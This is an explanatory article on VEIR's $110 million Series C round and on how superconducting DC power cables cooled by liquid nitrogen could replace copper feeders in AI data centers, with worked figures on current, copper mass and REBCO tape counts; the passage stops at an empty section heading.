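# VEIR's $110 million funding round and superconducting power cables for AI data centers

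## What did VEIR announce in October 2026?

On October 8, 2026, VEIR announced that it had raised $110 million from investors to manufacture superconducting power cables and the equipment around them for AI data centers. The company, based in Woburn, Massachusetts, wants its cables to replace copper in these data centers. The cables' conductors lose almost all electrical resistance when liquid nitrogen keeps them at about −196 °C, so a thin cable can carry a very large current.

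VEIR raised the money in a Series C, usually the third lettered round in which a startup sells shares to venture investors. The venture capital firms Matter Venture Partners and Tyche Partners co-led the round. Dina (2026), in *Superconducting power startup VEIR raises $110M for AI data centres*, listed four new investors: LG Technology Ventures, the venture arm of the Korean LG group; Gates Frontier, an investment vehicle of Bill Gates; Sabanci Climate Ventures, which belongs to a Turkish conglomerate; and Hui Capital. Earlier backers, including Engine Ventures, Galvanize Climate Solutions, Piva Capital, Congruent Ventures and VXI Capital, invested again. Jendrischik (2026), in *Veir bringt Supraleiterkabel in KI-Rechenzentren*, noted that Tyche had also invested before.

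VEIR called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company had set out to raise. It used the same word for its previous round.

The company says the money will pay for more manufacturing capacity and new products. Ekonomim's *VEIR’den süperiletken güç teknolojisi için 110 milyon dolarlık dev finansman*, a Turkish account of the announcement, adds that VEIR wants to move from validating its technology to producing it commercially. It also reports that VEIR is building up its supply chain and its means of deployment while it prepares the first installations. VEIR has demonstrated a data center system that delivered 3 megawatts (3 million watts) through a single cable in a simulated facility.

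VEIR did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders can't tell how large a share of the company the $110 million bought. With the new money included, that amount would buy 27.5 percent of VEIR at a valuation of $400 million, but only 11 percent at $1 billion. VEIR also did not disclose any revenue from its systems or any independently verified savings for a customer, as Market Business News' *VEIR raises $110 million for superconducting data-center power systems* noted.

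VEIR didn't name its customers either. It says it is working with customers and partners on commercial deployments and on reference designs, which are standard plans showing how its equipment would fit into an AI data center. When it reported its demonstration in November 2025, VEIR expected to announce the first adopters "in the coming months" and to move toward full commercialization in 2026. Eleven months later, it raised its largest round without identifying one. Data center operators often keep their suppliers confidential, so VEIR may have undisclosed orders, but outsiders have none to examine.

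### The earlier rounds

VEIR says it was founded in 2019. It grew out of Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate investment firm founded by Bill Gates, where VEIR's co-founder and current chief executive, Tim Heidel, used to work. VEIR (2021) described itself as the first product of the firm's strategy of finding gaps in the market and creating companies to fill them. Gates Frontier is labeled a "new investor", but VEIR already had a connection to Gates through Breakthrough Energy Ventures.

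| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Sum of the rounds so far | Total stated at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Series A | $10 million | Breakthrough Energy Ventures | $10 million | "more than $12 million" |
| July 2023 | Series A-2 | $24.9 million | None named | $34.9 million | $36.7 million in private capital |
| January 2025 | Series B | $75 million | Munich Re Ventures | $109.9 million | $115 million |
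| October 2026 | Series C | $110 million | Matter Venture Partners and Tyche Partners | $219.9 million | $225 million |

The four rounds add up to $219.9 million, about $5 million less than the $225 million that VEIR states. Some of the difference must be seed money raised before the Series A, because Congruent Ventures was already an investor when VEIR announced that round, and the company's total at that point exceeded the round by at least $2 million. The rest appeared between mid-2023 and the start of 2025. VEIR (2023) put its private capital at $36.7 million, and the $75 million Series B brings that to $111.7 million, but Data Center Dynamics' *Veir raises $75m to pilot superconducting transmission solution at data centers* gives $115 million. The remaining $3.3 million may be public grants, which the 2023 figure excludes, or a small investment that VEIR never announced. The overall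 discrepancy is only about 2 percent, so the stated total is credible.

VEIR's plans changed over these rounds. The Series A and A-2 were for high-capacity transmission lines that would bring renewable power to cities. In the Series B announcement, VEIR offered its cables to data centers, utilities and renewable energy developers. By the Series C, it put data centers first. Heidel discussed this change with Pierpoint (2026) in *Solving the AI data center power bottleneck with superconductors*. Nearly half of the money VEIR has raised came after the change.

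### What the round and its backers indicate

A company that raises a Series C usually has a working product and some customers, and uses the money to build more, sell more and widen its range. Oxide, a maker of rack-sized computers also founded in 2019, raised a $200 million Series C in February 2026 for much the same purposes, listing its product roadmap, manufacturing and customer support (Oxide, 2026). But one of Oxide's investors justified the deal by how quickly customers were adopting its product. VEIR's investors are taking more risk because they are paying for a factory before any customer is publicly known.

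The choice of lead investors provides some information about VEIR, because a lead normally negotiates the price and examines the company most closely. VEIR did not name Matter among its backers in earlier rounds, so at least one of the two leads seems to have had no existing stake to protect. Tyche did have a stake, but it had also been able to watch the company's work for almost two years as a shareholder before it chose to lead.

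Three of VEIR's corporate backers could in principle become its customers or partners. One is Microsoft, among the world's largest data center operators, which invested in the Series B through its Climate Innovation Fund. Brandon Middaugh, the fund's senior director, said at the time that carbon-free electricity needs better grid infrastructure to deliver it. Microsoft's engineers have since become interested in using superconducting cables in the company's own buildings. In *Can high temperature superconductors transform the power infrastructure of datacenters*, Microsoft writes that it is "investigating" the technology, quotes Heidel, and identifies VEIR as one of the fund's holdings. It also quotes the head of American Superconductor, another supplier, but mentions no purchase from either company. The investment is fair evidence that a sophisticated buyer considers the idea worth following,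 but not that Microsoft has placed an order.

National Grid, which delivers electricity and gas in Britain and the northeastern United States, also invested in the Series B through its venture arm, National Grid Partners. It and VEIR had already announced a five-year collaboration on superconducting transmission in October 2022, with tests expected at National Grid's site in Millbury, Massachusetts, and in the UK. A utility's engineers know a great deal about what can go wrong with a power cable, so their willingness to spend time on this one is some evidence in its favor. But they were interested in transmission lines, and a utility's approval of an outdoor line would not settle whether a data center operator should run liquid nitrogen near its servers.

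LG has the most direct commercial reason to be interested in the data center product. According to LG (2025), its affiliate LG CNS designs, builds and manages AI data centers, while other parts of the group supply the chillers that cool them and the batteries that keep them running during a power failure. A compact power cable would fit alongside these products. The venture arm also exists partly to scout for the affiliates. LG (2023) reported that the affiliates' technology chiefs had come to its Silicon Valley summit to look for opportunities with startups. By then, however, the venture arm had put about 400 billion won into small stakes in 60 companies, too many for LG to be planning to build its business around each one.

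Munich Re Ventures, which led the Series B, belongs to a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Its director Timur Davis said at the time that "risk transfer mechanisms" have a vital role in getting new grid technologies adopted. Insurance against the failure of an unfamiliar cable could well reassure a cautious buyer, but Davis did not announce any for VEIR.

Munich Re Ventures, Microsoft's fund and National Grid Partners, which all invested in the Series B, do not appear in press lists of the investors who returned for the Series C. Neither does Breakthrough Energy Ventures. The lists are incomplete, so any of the four may have invested again.

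### What VEIR sells

VEIR sells its superconducting cable with the cooling equipment it needs to work. The system consists of the cable, cryogenic (very low temperature) cooling, controls, monitoring, and termination units, which carry current between the cold superconductor and ordinary room-temperature metal at each end. Heidel told the trade magazine POWER that VEIR designs these parts to work together and to meet the reliability targets of utilities and data centers. Buyers need to evaluate the whole system, because replacing a copper cable with it gives them a smaller cable but also a cooling plant to maintain.

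VEIR says in a job advertisement that its "initial focus" is AI data centers behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of the meter where a utility measures the electricity it sells. In a data center, this is the operator's own network. It typically starts at an on-site substation, where transformers reduce the voltage of the incoming supply, and continues through switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that connect or isolate each part) and further transformers to the computers.

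Starting behind the meter has practical advantages. A new transmission line may cross many owners' land and need permits from several authorities, and a utility has to satisfy its industry's standards before it installs a new kind of conductor on its towers. A behind-the-meter site has a single owner, which decides what to install, subject to electrical and building codes. That owner also wants to move quickly. Heidel says data center development often takes months, while major grid upgrades take years.

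The choice also limits what the product can do, because a cable behind the meter only moves electricity that has already reached the site. It doesn't generate power or shorten the wait for a grid connection, which is the harder problem for many planned data centers. VEIR makes the narrower claim that its systems can carry far more power than copper through a given space, and so save materials and installation work.

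### Volts, amperes and watts

Voltage, in volts (V), is the electrical pressure that drives charge through a conductor. Current, in amperes (A), is the rate at which the charge flows. Power, in watts (W), is the rate at which the flow delivers energy, and it is the product of the other two:

P = V × I

where P is power, V is voltage and I is current. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts and a megawatt (MW) a million. An operator can therefore deliver the same power with a high voltage and a small current or with a low voltage and a large one. VEIR designed the low-voltage system in its demonstration for up to 800 volts. At 800 volts, 3 megawatts requires 3,000,000 ÷ 800 = 3,750 amperes. At 400 volts it would take 7,500.

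This form of the formula applies to direct current (DC), which flows steadily in one direction. Alternating current (AC) repeatedly reverses direction, completing 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. Grids use AC largely because a transformer can raise or lower its voltage with little loss. They usually send it as three-phase power, over three conductors whose cycles are staggered. The formula then becomes P = √3 × V × I, if voltage and current rise and fall together. At 13,800 volts, a common medium voltage in the United States, 3 megawatts of three-phase power needs about 126 amperes in each conductor. Computer chips run on DC at around one volt, so the operator has to convert AC to DC and lower the voltage somewhere between the grid and the chip. As the voltage falls, the current needed for the same power rises.

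Large currents are a problem because ordinary conductors have resistance, which engineers measure in ohms and write as R. Resistance has two effects. It uses up some of the voltage along the way (a drop of I × R), and it turns part of the power into heat:

P(heat) = I² × R

A copper conductor with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm loses 1 volt and gives off 1,000 watts of heat when it carries 1,000 amperes. At 2,000 amperes it loses 2 volts and gives off 4,000 watts. Doubling the current doubles the power the conductor carries at a given voltage, but quadruples the heat. The usual remedy is to add metal, since a thicker conductor has less resistance. A superconductor carrying direct current has no resistance, so it loses no voltage and gives off no heat along its cold length, but cooling it takes energy.

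Inside a data center, a feeder is a cable, or a set of cables side by side, that carries power from one piece of electrical equipment to another, such as from a transformer to a switchboard. A busbar is a rigid copper or aluminum bar that distributes a large current within a room or cabinet. A rack is the cabinet of servers that receives the power, and the industry measures a data center's power density in kilowatts per rack. VEIR describes AI racks that need more than 500 kilowatts each. At 800 volts, one such rack draws more than 625 amperes.

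VEIR says its cables deliver up to ten times the power of conventional ones at the same voltage. Since power is voltage times current (P = V × I), this implies that one of its cables can carry up to ten times the current. Higher current also allows a line to deliver the same power at a lower voltage. Heidel described the company's transmission lines this way in MIT News' *Startup aims to transform the power grid with superconducting transmission lines*: "We can deploy much higher power levels at much lower voltage."

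## Why would an AI data center want to replace copper cables?

Copper has carried almost all the power inside data centers until now, and it works well when the current is modest or the distance is short. But AI has increased the current, because operators are putting more computing power into each rack. The amount of copper needed to supply each rack grows quickly as a result, especially over long routes at low voltage.

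### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity leaves a power plant on transmission lines at hundreds of thousands of volts. Transformers at the data center's substation lower it to medium voltage, and cables carry it to the buildings on campus. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the usual route from there. Another transformer lowers the voltage to 480 volts AC, or 400 in Europe and Asia. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries take over if the grid fails, and into a busway, a long enclosed conducting bar that feeds the racks.

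Inside each rack, power supplies convert the AC to DC at around 50 volts, and a copper busbar carries the current to the trays that hold the chips. Converters on each tray lower the voltage again, in two steps, to less than 1 volt.

A better cable can help in the middle of this route, between the substation and the buildings and from each building's transformers to the rows of racks. It can't help at the end, where the current crosses only a short stretch of circuit board. The chips on a tray draw hundreds or thousands of amperes at under 1 volt, so engineers have to place the last converters right beside them.

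A cable on the campus also can't help with the first part of the route, since it generates no power and, as Market Business News pointed out, does not automatically secure a grid connection. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to build a data center at 18 to 36 months and the time for the grid's side of the work at 5 to 10 years. The paper lists full waits, from planning to connection, of 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia and 10 in Tokyo.

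### How much power does a rack need?

An ordinary server rack draws from a few kilowatts to a few tens of kilowatts. In 2022, two researchers assumed 10-kilowatt racks when estimating the cost of superconducting busbars for data centers, according to *Emerging tech* (Judge, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers.

AI racks need far more power. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sells them in complete racks of 72. A rack of the previous generation, the GB300, peaks at about 142 kilowatts, according to an engineering blog by manishklach. NVIDIA's documentation lists a maximum design power of 227 kilowatts for the current generation, Vera Rubin, and a product page from the server maker Supermicro, *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, gives the same number for the cooling. A rack will often draw less than 227 kilowatts, which is a planning limit,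 but NVIDIA tells operators to size the wiring near the racks for that limit, so it is the right figure for judging cables.

NVIDIA began shipping these racks to paying customers in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The article estimated that the expected $20 billion in sales would equal 2,550 to 3,975 racks if NVIDIA sold the chips only in racks. NVIDIA confirmed on November 17 that the product had shipped. By then, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were running Vera Rubin racks in their clouds, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

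The larger power figures quoted for AI racks describe racks that nobody can buy yet. The 600 kilowatts in the title of Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* refers to Kyber, a denser design that NVIDIA had planned for 2027. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped to 2028, according to James (2026), *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. The firm blamed a large circuit board in the middle of the rack that is hard to manufacture. It also said that NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap made of two current racks after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. NVIDIA denied the delay, according to the headline of Tu (2026), *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, and in November its interim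 chief executive called the roadmap "on track". NVIDIA has said that its power equipment will support even larger racks, of 1 megawatt, from 2027.

The racks of more than 500 kilowatts that VEIR describes are still plans, and the densest NVIDIA rack that operators can install today needs less than half as much power. A delay to Kyber would weaken VEIR's case only somewhat, because a feeder usually supplies many racks. Supermicro's standard building block for Vera Rubin contains 1,152 chips in 16 racks and has a power budget of 5 megawatts. At 480 volts AC, that takes about 6,000 amperes in each of three conductors. Judge put the capacity of today's data center busbars at around 500 amperes, though manufacturers make much higher-capacity ones. A 500-ampere busbar at 480 volts can carry about 416 kilowatts, enough for one Vera Rubin rack but not for two.

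### Why the copper adds up

Delivering one megawatt takes about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, but 1,250 amperes at 800 volts. Resistive heat rises with the square of the current, so the 54-volt current, which is almost 15 times as large, would produce about 220 times as much heat in the same conductor.

A conductor has to be thick enough that it doesn't get too hot or lose too much voltage before the power reaches the equipment at the other end. On a long low-voltage route, the voltage limit requires more copper than the heat limit does.

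Take a DC route of length L. The current has to go out and come back, so it passes through 2L of copper. The resistance of that copper is

R = ρ × 2L / A

where A is the cross-section of the conductor and ρ is copper's resistivity, a property of the metal (about 1.72 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres at 20 °C). Suppose the designer allows the route to lose a fraction k of the voltage, for example 1 percent. The voltage lost is I × R, so the designer needs I × R = k × V. Solving for the cross-section gives

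A = 2 × ρ × L × I / (k × V)

A route twice as long therefore needs a conductor twice as thick, just to keep the loss at 1 percent. It also needs twice the length of that thicker conductor. The mass of copper is its density D times its length times its cross-section. With I = P / V, that comes to

mass = D × 2L × A = 4 × D × ρ × L² × P / (k × V²)

The mass grows with the square of the distance and falls with the square of the voltage.

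Delivering 1 megawatt at 800 volts with a 1 percent loss allows a voltage drop of 8 volts along the route. Over 200 metres, that requires a copper cross-section of about 1,075 square millimetres in each direction, or about 3.9 tonnes of copper at 8,960 kilograms per cubic metre. Over 500 metres, the cross-section grows to about 2,690 square millimetres and the mass to about 24 tonnes, so 2.5 times the distance requires 6.25 times the copper. *Solving Data Center Power Bottlenecks*, a paper that argues for superconducting feeders, gives the same masses. Both sets of figures exclude insulation and supports.

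The amount of copper needed depends on the cable's temperature and how much loss the designer accepts. Copper's resistance rises as it warms, so a cable running at 70 °C would need about a fifth more metal. The 1 percent allowance is also strict. At 3 percent, the 500-metre route would need only 8 tonnes, but the copper would give off 30 kilowatts of heat instead of 10.

The square law also doesn't apply to short routes, where heating determines how thick the copper must be. The copper in the superconductor paper carries about 2.1 amperes per square millimetre. At that loading, an 800-volt DC route loses about 0.07 volts per metre, counting both conductors, and reaches the 8-volt allowance after about 110 metres. Shorter routes need the same thickness to keep the copper cool, so its mass grows in proportion to the distance.

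### What this means in a building

Electricians can't easily bend or pull a single conductor of several thousand square millimetres, so they run many smaller cables side by side. The 5-megawatt block of 16 racks, fed at 800 volts from 200 metres away with a 1 percent loss, would need 22 cables of 500 square millimetres each, containing 19 tonnes of copper. These cables take up space needed for cooling pipes and network cabling. They also warm each other, so designers often have to space them out or make them thicker. Heidel told POWER that behind the meter "the constraint is often physical as much as electrical", and cited limited space for switchgear, busway and feeders.

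Weight and heat become serious problems in larger blocks. The superconductor paper describes a 75-megawatt block that receives all its power at 800 volts over 200 metres. The copper weighs 809 kilograms per metre of route, or about 162 tonnes in total, and the building has to support it. The voltage drops by 16 volts, or 2 percent, along the route, which turns 1.5 megawatts of power into heat. If the route runs indoors, the cooling system has to remove that heat too. The paper also says that copper distribution can waste up to about 10 percent of the power as heat, but the loss in its own example is only 2 percent. Losses of 1 or 2 percent are more realistic for a well-designed feeder. A superconducting cable would save energy only if its cooling used less than the copper loses.

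Designers rarely build anything like this 75-megawatt example because it is cheaper to carry medium voltage most of the way and put the transformers, power supplies and batteries close to the racks, which keeps the low-voltage part of the route short. This saves a great deal of copper, but the equipment takes up space near the computers, and each group of racks needs its own. According to the paper, one of copper's main drawbacks is that voltage loss determines where an operator can put the power rooms. With a conductor that loses no voltage, the operator could put these rooms together at the edge of the building or outside it.

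### Where the 200 kilograms comes from

In a 2025 technical blog post, NVIDIA argued for replacing 54-volt power distribution inside racks with 800 volts. It wrote that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts would require "up to 200 kg of copper busbar". Articles about AI power often shorten this to say that a 1-megawatt rack needs 200 kilograms of copper.

That is plausible. Two copper bars as tall as a 2-metre rack, weighing 200 kilograms together, would each have a cross-section of about 56 square centimetres. At 18,500 amperes, each would carry 3.3 amperes per square millimetre, which is above the limit for feeders in the superconductor paper but not extreme. Cooling a bar also lets it carry more current, and manishklach lists a liquid-cooled busbar among the changes in Vera Rubin.

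The figure depends almost entirely on the rack running at 54 volts. At 800 volts and the same loading, the bars would weigh about 13.5 kilograms. NVIDIA was describing a design it wanted to abandon, and the power supplies were a bigger problem than the copper. At 1 megawatt, a 54-volt rack's power supplies would take up as many as 64 rack units (the 44-millimetre-high slots in a rack), leaving no room for computers.

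The post originally said, incorrectly, that the rack busbars in a 1-gigawatt data center could require half a million tons of copper. A reader on the discussion page hosted by NVIDIA calculated that a thousand racks at 200 kilograms each come to 200 tonnes, 2,500 times less. Another reader suggested that NVIDIA had meant half a million pounds, about 227 tonnes. NVIDIA has since changed the figure to 200,000 kilograms, but half a million tons still appears in the superconductor paper.

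Even the correct figure is a poor argument for VEIR's cables, because it describes a bar inside the rack, while VEIR's cables would replace the feeders leading to the rack. Judge describes a superconducting design by the German company Vision Electric that brings 800 volts DC to the rows of racks and then lowers it to 48 volts for distribution within each rack. That design keeps the low-voltage bar, which a higher voltage inside the rack would eliminate whatever metal the feeder was made of.

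### Is copper a "fundamental limitation"?

Dina reported that Weijie Yun, managing partner of Tyche Partners, said "the physics of copper has become a fundamental limitation". Tyche co-led VEIR's round, so Yun has a financial interest in the claim, but part of it is correct. Copper's resistivity is a property of the metal, and manufacturers can't improve it much. Silver is the only metal that conducts better at room temperature, and only by a few percent.

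That limits how well copper conducts, but an operator can still deliver more power by adding metal or raising the voltage. The table shows how much copper is needed to deliver 1 megawatt at four voltages. Each amount is enough to keep the voltage loss to at most 1 percent and, to control heat, the current to at most 2.1 amperes per square millimetre. The AC rows assume three-phase power and account only for resistance.

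| Voltage | Current | Distance at which voltage loss becomes the stricter limit | Copper for 20 m | Copper for 200 m | Copper for 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 V DC | 18,500 A | 8 m | 8.5 t | 850 t | 5,300 t |
| 480 V AC | 1,200 A | 80 m | 0.3 t | 8 t | 50 t |
| 800 V DC | 1,250 A | 110 m | 0.2 t | 3.9 t | 24 t |
| 13,800 V AC | 42 A | 2,200 m | 0.01 t | 0.1 t | 0.3 t |

Yun is right at 54 volts for any distance beyond the rack itself, because delivering 1 megawatt across a building would take an impractical 850 tonnes of copper. The claim is wrong for a load of this size at 13,800 volts, where about 100 kilograms of copper is enough for 200 metres.

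The two middle rows are less clear-cut. Most of today's AI data centers distribute AC at a few hundred volts, and NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes equipment, expected in 2027, that will feed a whole row of racks with up to 2 megawatts at 800 volts DC. Over 20 metres, a few hundred kilograms of copper per megawatt is manageable. Over several hundred metres, the copper weighs tens of tonnes per megawatt, and a block of 5 or 10 megawatts needs 5 or 10 times as much. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* calls the currents needed for hundreds of kilowatts at 415 or 480 volts extreme. That is an exaggeration for a single Vera Rubin rack, which draws about 270 amperes at 480 volts, but fair for a long feeder that supplies a hall full of them.

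Very large loads cause the same problem even at medium voltage. The superconductor paper gives the example of 300 megawatts at 33,000 volts, which takes about 5,250 amperes in each phase and, by its estimate, dozens of large copper conductors. The difficulties are heat and the width of the trench or cable tray, while voltage loss matters little. The operator can reduce both difficulties by raising the voltage again, but that requires another substation.

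Copper therefore imposes a hard limit only at very low voltages. It is expensive and bulky for feeders that carry several megawatts at 480 or 800 volts over more than about 100 metres. VEIR's cable is most useful for these feeders, but an operator can usually avoid them by bringing medium voltage closer to the racks. Judge notes that this has drawbacks: it puts more electrical equipment into rooms that are already crowded, and it affects safety, efficiency and cost. Operators have the strongest reason to replace copper if they can't spare that space or would gain a lot by filling it with computers.

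## How does a superconducting power cable work?

A copper feeder has to be thicker on a longer route, but a superconductor carrying direct current does not. This is true only while the superconductor is cold, and most of the cable's bulk is there to keep it cold.

### Temperature, current and magnetic field

In an ordinary metal, the electrons carrying a current collide with vibrating atoms and impurities, and the energy they lose becomes heat. When a superconductor cools below its critical temperature, its electrons form pairs that move through the material without losing energy in this way, so it has no resistance to a steady current.

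The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvins (4 K, or −269 °C). Reaching that temperature takes liquid helium, which is scarce and expensive. In 1986, physicists found the first of a new family of ceramic superconductors, and by early 1987 they had one that worked above 77 K (−196 °C), the boiling point of nitrogen at atmospheric pressure. *New HTS Cooling Method Can Help with Transmission Line Siting*, a paper by VEIR's staff (Conant, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), describes how thousands of scientists met in a New York hotel that March to discuss the discovery.

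These ceramics are called "high-temperature superconductors" (HTS) because they work at higher temperatures than the older materials. They still operate at −196 °C, but the liquid nitrogen that cools them is cheap. Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, and gas companies sell the liquid in bulk. Conant and colleagues estimate that using it cuts cooling costs about tenfold.

The high-temperature superconductor (HTS) in today's power cables is usually rare-earth barium copper oxide, or REBCO. It stops superconducting above a critical temperature of about 90 K (−183 °C), the top of the range given in Idaho National Laboratory's *High Temperature Superconductors*. Boiling nitrogen therefore keeps it only about 13 degrees below that temperature.

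Even below 90 K, resistance returns if the current or the magnetic field is too high. A superconductor's critical current is the largest current it can carry without resistance at a given temperature and field. Warming the material or putting it in a stronger field lowers that limit.

The current in a cable creates a magnetic field. At 3,750 amperes, a tube 30 millimetres across has a field of about 0.05 tesla at its surface, roughly a thousand times the Earth's. In a round cable, this field runs along the flat faces of the superconducting tapes. Fields in that direction affect REBCO least, so the critical current falls only modestly.

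Temperature matters more. Between about 65 K and 90 K, the critical current of a REBCO tape falls roughly in a straight line:

Ic(T) ≈ Ic(77 K) × (90 − T) / 13

where Ic is the critical current and T is the temperature in kelvins. Warming the tape from 77 K to 79 K costs about 15 percent of its capacity, while cooling it to 68 K adds almost 70 percent. For this reason, *Cooling of long superconducting cables with liquid nitrogen* recommends making the coolant as cold as possible.

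### From the tape to the cable

REBCO is a brittle ceramic, so manufacturers can't draw it into wire as they do with copper. They deposit it as a thin film on a metal ribbon instead. A typical HTS tape is 4 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres thick, and almost all of it is ordinary metal.

| Layer | Typical thickness | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel-alloy ribbon | 50 micrometres | Gives the tape its strength |
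| Oxide buffer layers | Under 1 micrometre | Line up the REBCO crystals and keep nickel out of them |
| REBCO film | 1 to 2 micrometres | Carries the current |
| Silver | About 2 micrometres | Protects the film and connects it electrically to the copper |
| Copper, on both faces | 5 to 20 micrometres each | Carries the current briefly if the film cannot |

The crystals have to line up because current passes poorly between misaligned ones. *Overhead Superconducting Power Transmission*, another article by VEIR's engineers (Shields, Ashworth and colleagues), points out that one bad stretch limits the whole tape. Longer tapes are more likely to contain such a stretch, so manufacturers have to reject more of them, which makes them more expensive per metre.

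The manufacturer winds many tapes in a spiral around a central tube or core, called a former. The spiral lets the cable bend and the tapes shrink as they cool without straining the ceramic. The abstracts of VEIR's patents in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Veir, Inc* describe the layers around the tapes. Coolant flows through a gap around the tapes, and a thermally insulating jacket encloses the gap. The electrical insulation can go either directly around the tapes or outside the jacket.

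That choice affects safety. VEIR's overhead lines use the second arrangement without a solid insulating layer. The steel jacket is live at the line's full voltage, and the surrounding air insulates it. Inside a building, people can get close to the cable, so a live jacket would need insulation or a barrier around it. If the insulation is around the tapes instead, the designer can connect the jacket to earth but needs an insulating material that doesn't crack in the cold.

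An 800-volt cable doesn't need much insulation, so its layout can be compact. *DC Superconducting Cables for present and future power needs* (Morandi, Fabbri and colleagues, 2026) shows how layout usually depends on voltage. At 10,000 to 20,000 volts, designers can place one pole of a DC circuit (its positive or negative conductor) around the other in the same jacket. Above 100,000 volts, each pole has its own jacket. An 800-volt cable could easily hold both poles in one jacket.

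The jacket, called a cryostat, works like a vacuum flask, with one steel pipe inside another and a vacuum between them. The vacuum leaves little air to carry heat inward, and layers of reflective foil block most of the radiated heat. Some heat still gets through the foil and the spacers that hold the pipes apart. This leak is small, about 2 watts per metre in the busbars Judge describes, but it continues whether or not the cable is carrying power.

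A cryostat that loses its vacuum lets in far more heat. In 2001, engineers installed three superconducting cables to replace nine copper ones at a Detroit Edison substation. Conant and colleagues report that the utility never energized the new cables, partly because their vacuum jackets leaked.

### How many tapes does 3 megawatts need?

A 3-megawatt DC cable at 800 volts carries 3,750 amperes out through one pole and back through the other. The number of tapes in each pole depends on the critical current of a tape and how close to that limit the designer is willing to run each tape.

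A critical current of 120 amperes at 77 K is a reasonable assumption for a 4-millimetre tape. IEEE's *Superconducting transmission lines* reports more than 300 amperes per square millimetre for commercial tapes, which matches this assumption if the figure refers to the tape's whole cross-section of 0.4 square millimetres. If the designer leaves a 20 percent margin, each tape carries at most 96 amperes. Each pole then needs 3,750 ÷ 96 = 39.1 tapes, rounded up to 40, and the two poles need 80.

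The designer has to base this number on the warmest part of the cable. The straight-line rule gives the following results with the same margin:

| Warmest temperature in the cable | Critical current per tape | Current allowed per tape | Tapes per pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 K | 138 A | 111 A | 34 |
| 77 K | 120 A | 96 A | 40 |
| 79 K | 102 A | 81 A | 47 |

VEIR's announcement of its 3-megawatt demonstration doesn't give the number of tapes. Better tapes would reduce it, while a larger margin would increase it.

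The 40 tapes in one pole have a combined cross-section of 16 square millimetres. Copper would need almost 1,800 square millimetres to carry the same current at 2.1 amperes per square millimetre, the loading used earlier for feeders. The finished cables differ much less in size, because the superconducting one also contains nitrogen, steel and vacuum. The 800-volt busbar that Vision Electric designed for data centers is 200 millimetres in diameter, according to Judge. A cryostat takes up nearly the same space whether the tapes inside carry 3,750 amperes or several times as much, so a superconducting cable saves the most space at very high currents.

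### The ends of the cable

In each termination, the current passes through a copper conductor called a current lead, which is about 300 K at one end and 77 K at the other.

The lead lets in heat because metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. Making the lead thinner reduces the heat it conducts from the room but raises its electrical resistance, so the current generates more heat inside it. The best compromise for a simple copper lead between these temperatures is about 45 watts of heat for every 1,000 amperes, or about 170 watts per lead at 3,750 amperes.

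A cable with two poles needs four leads, however long it is. In a long transmission line, the leads let in little heat compared with what leaks in along the cryostat, but in a data center cable of 100 or 200 metres they can let in more.

The termination also has to allow for the cable shrinking as it cools. Steel and copper contract by about 0.3 percent between room temperature and 77 K, so a 100-metre cable shortens by about 30 centimetres. Morandi and colleagues list this contraction among the things a termination has to manage, along with the temperature difference and the electrical stress on the insulation. They also note that manufacturing and transport limit a single piece of cable to between 100 and 500 metres, so longer routes need joints.

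### Why direct current suits a superconductor

A magnetic field enters REBCO as many tiny threads of magnetism, called flux vortices. Defects in the crystal hold the vortices in place. A steady current produces a steady field, so the vortices stay where they are and the current loses no energy to them.

When the current changes, its magnetic field changes, and vortices move into or out of the material. Moving them past the defects takes energy, which turns into heat. Alternating current at 60 cycles per second forces them to move back and forth continuously. Its changing field also heats the copper and steel around the superconductor by driving small currents in them. All of this heat, called AC loss, is produced inside the cryostat, where removing a watt of heat takes many watts of electricity.

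Even with direct current, the loss isn't exactly zero. Resistance returns gradually as the current approaches its limit, so manufacturers define the critical current as the current that produces 1 microvolt (a millionth of a volt) along each centimetre of tape. Close to that point, the voltage follows a steep curve:

E = E₀ × (I / Ic)ⁿ

where E is the voltage per centimetre, E₀ is 1 microvolt per centimetre, I is the current and n is typically about 25. One pole with 40 tapes at 77 K has a critical current of 4,800 amperes. At 3,750 amperes, it produces less than a thousandth of a watt per metre. A copper pole at the loading above would produce about 135 watts. Morandi and colleagues are therefore right to say that a DC cable has "no practical loss" in the superconductor itself.

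Direct current also saves tape. An AC cable needs a shield around each conductor to contain its magnetic field. Nearly the full current flows in that shield, so it needs as much superconductor as the core. In a DC cable, current flows in the shield only when the load changes or a fault occurs, so the shield can be made of ordinary copper.

However, direct current in a data center isn't steady. Thousands of AI chips working on the same calculation can start and pause together, which makes the power they draw rise and fall sharply. Morandi and colleagues warn that large fluctuations in the current will affect the design of a superconducting supply.

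Changes in the load probably add little heat. For currents well below the critical current, the loss per cycle is roughly proportional to the cube of the swing in current. A load that moves between half and full current once a second has a quarter of the swing of 60 Hz AC with the same peak, and 60 times fewer cycles, so by this rule it loses almost 4,000 times less energy in the superconductor. The peaks are a bigger concern, because the cable needs enough tapes for the highest current, even if the average is much lower.

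### The usual way to keep a cable cold

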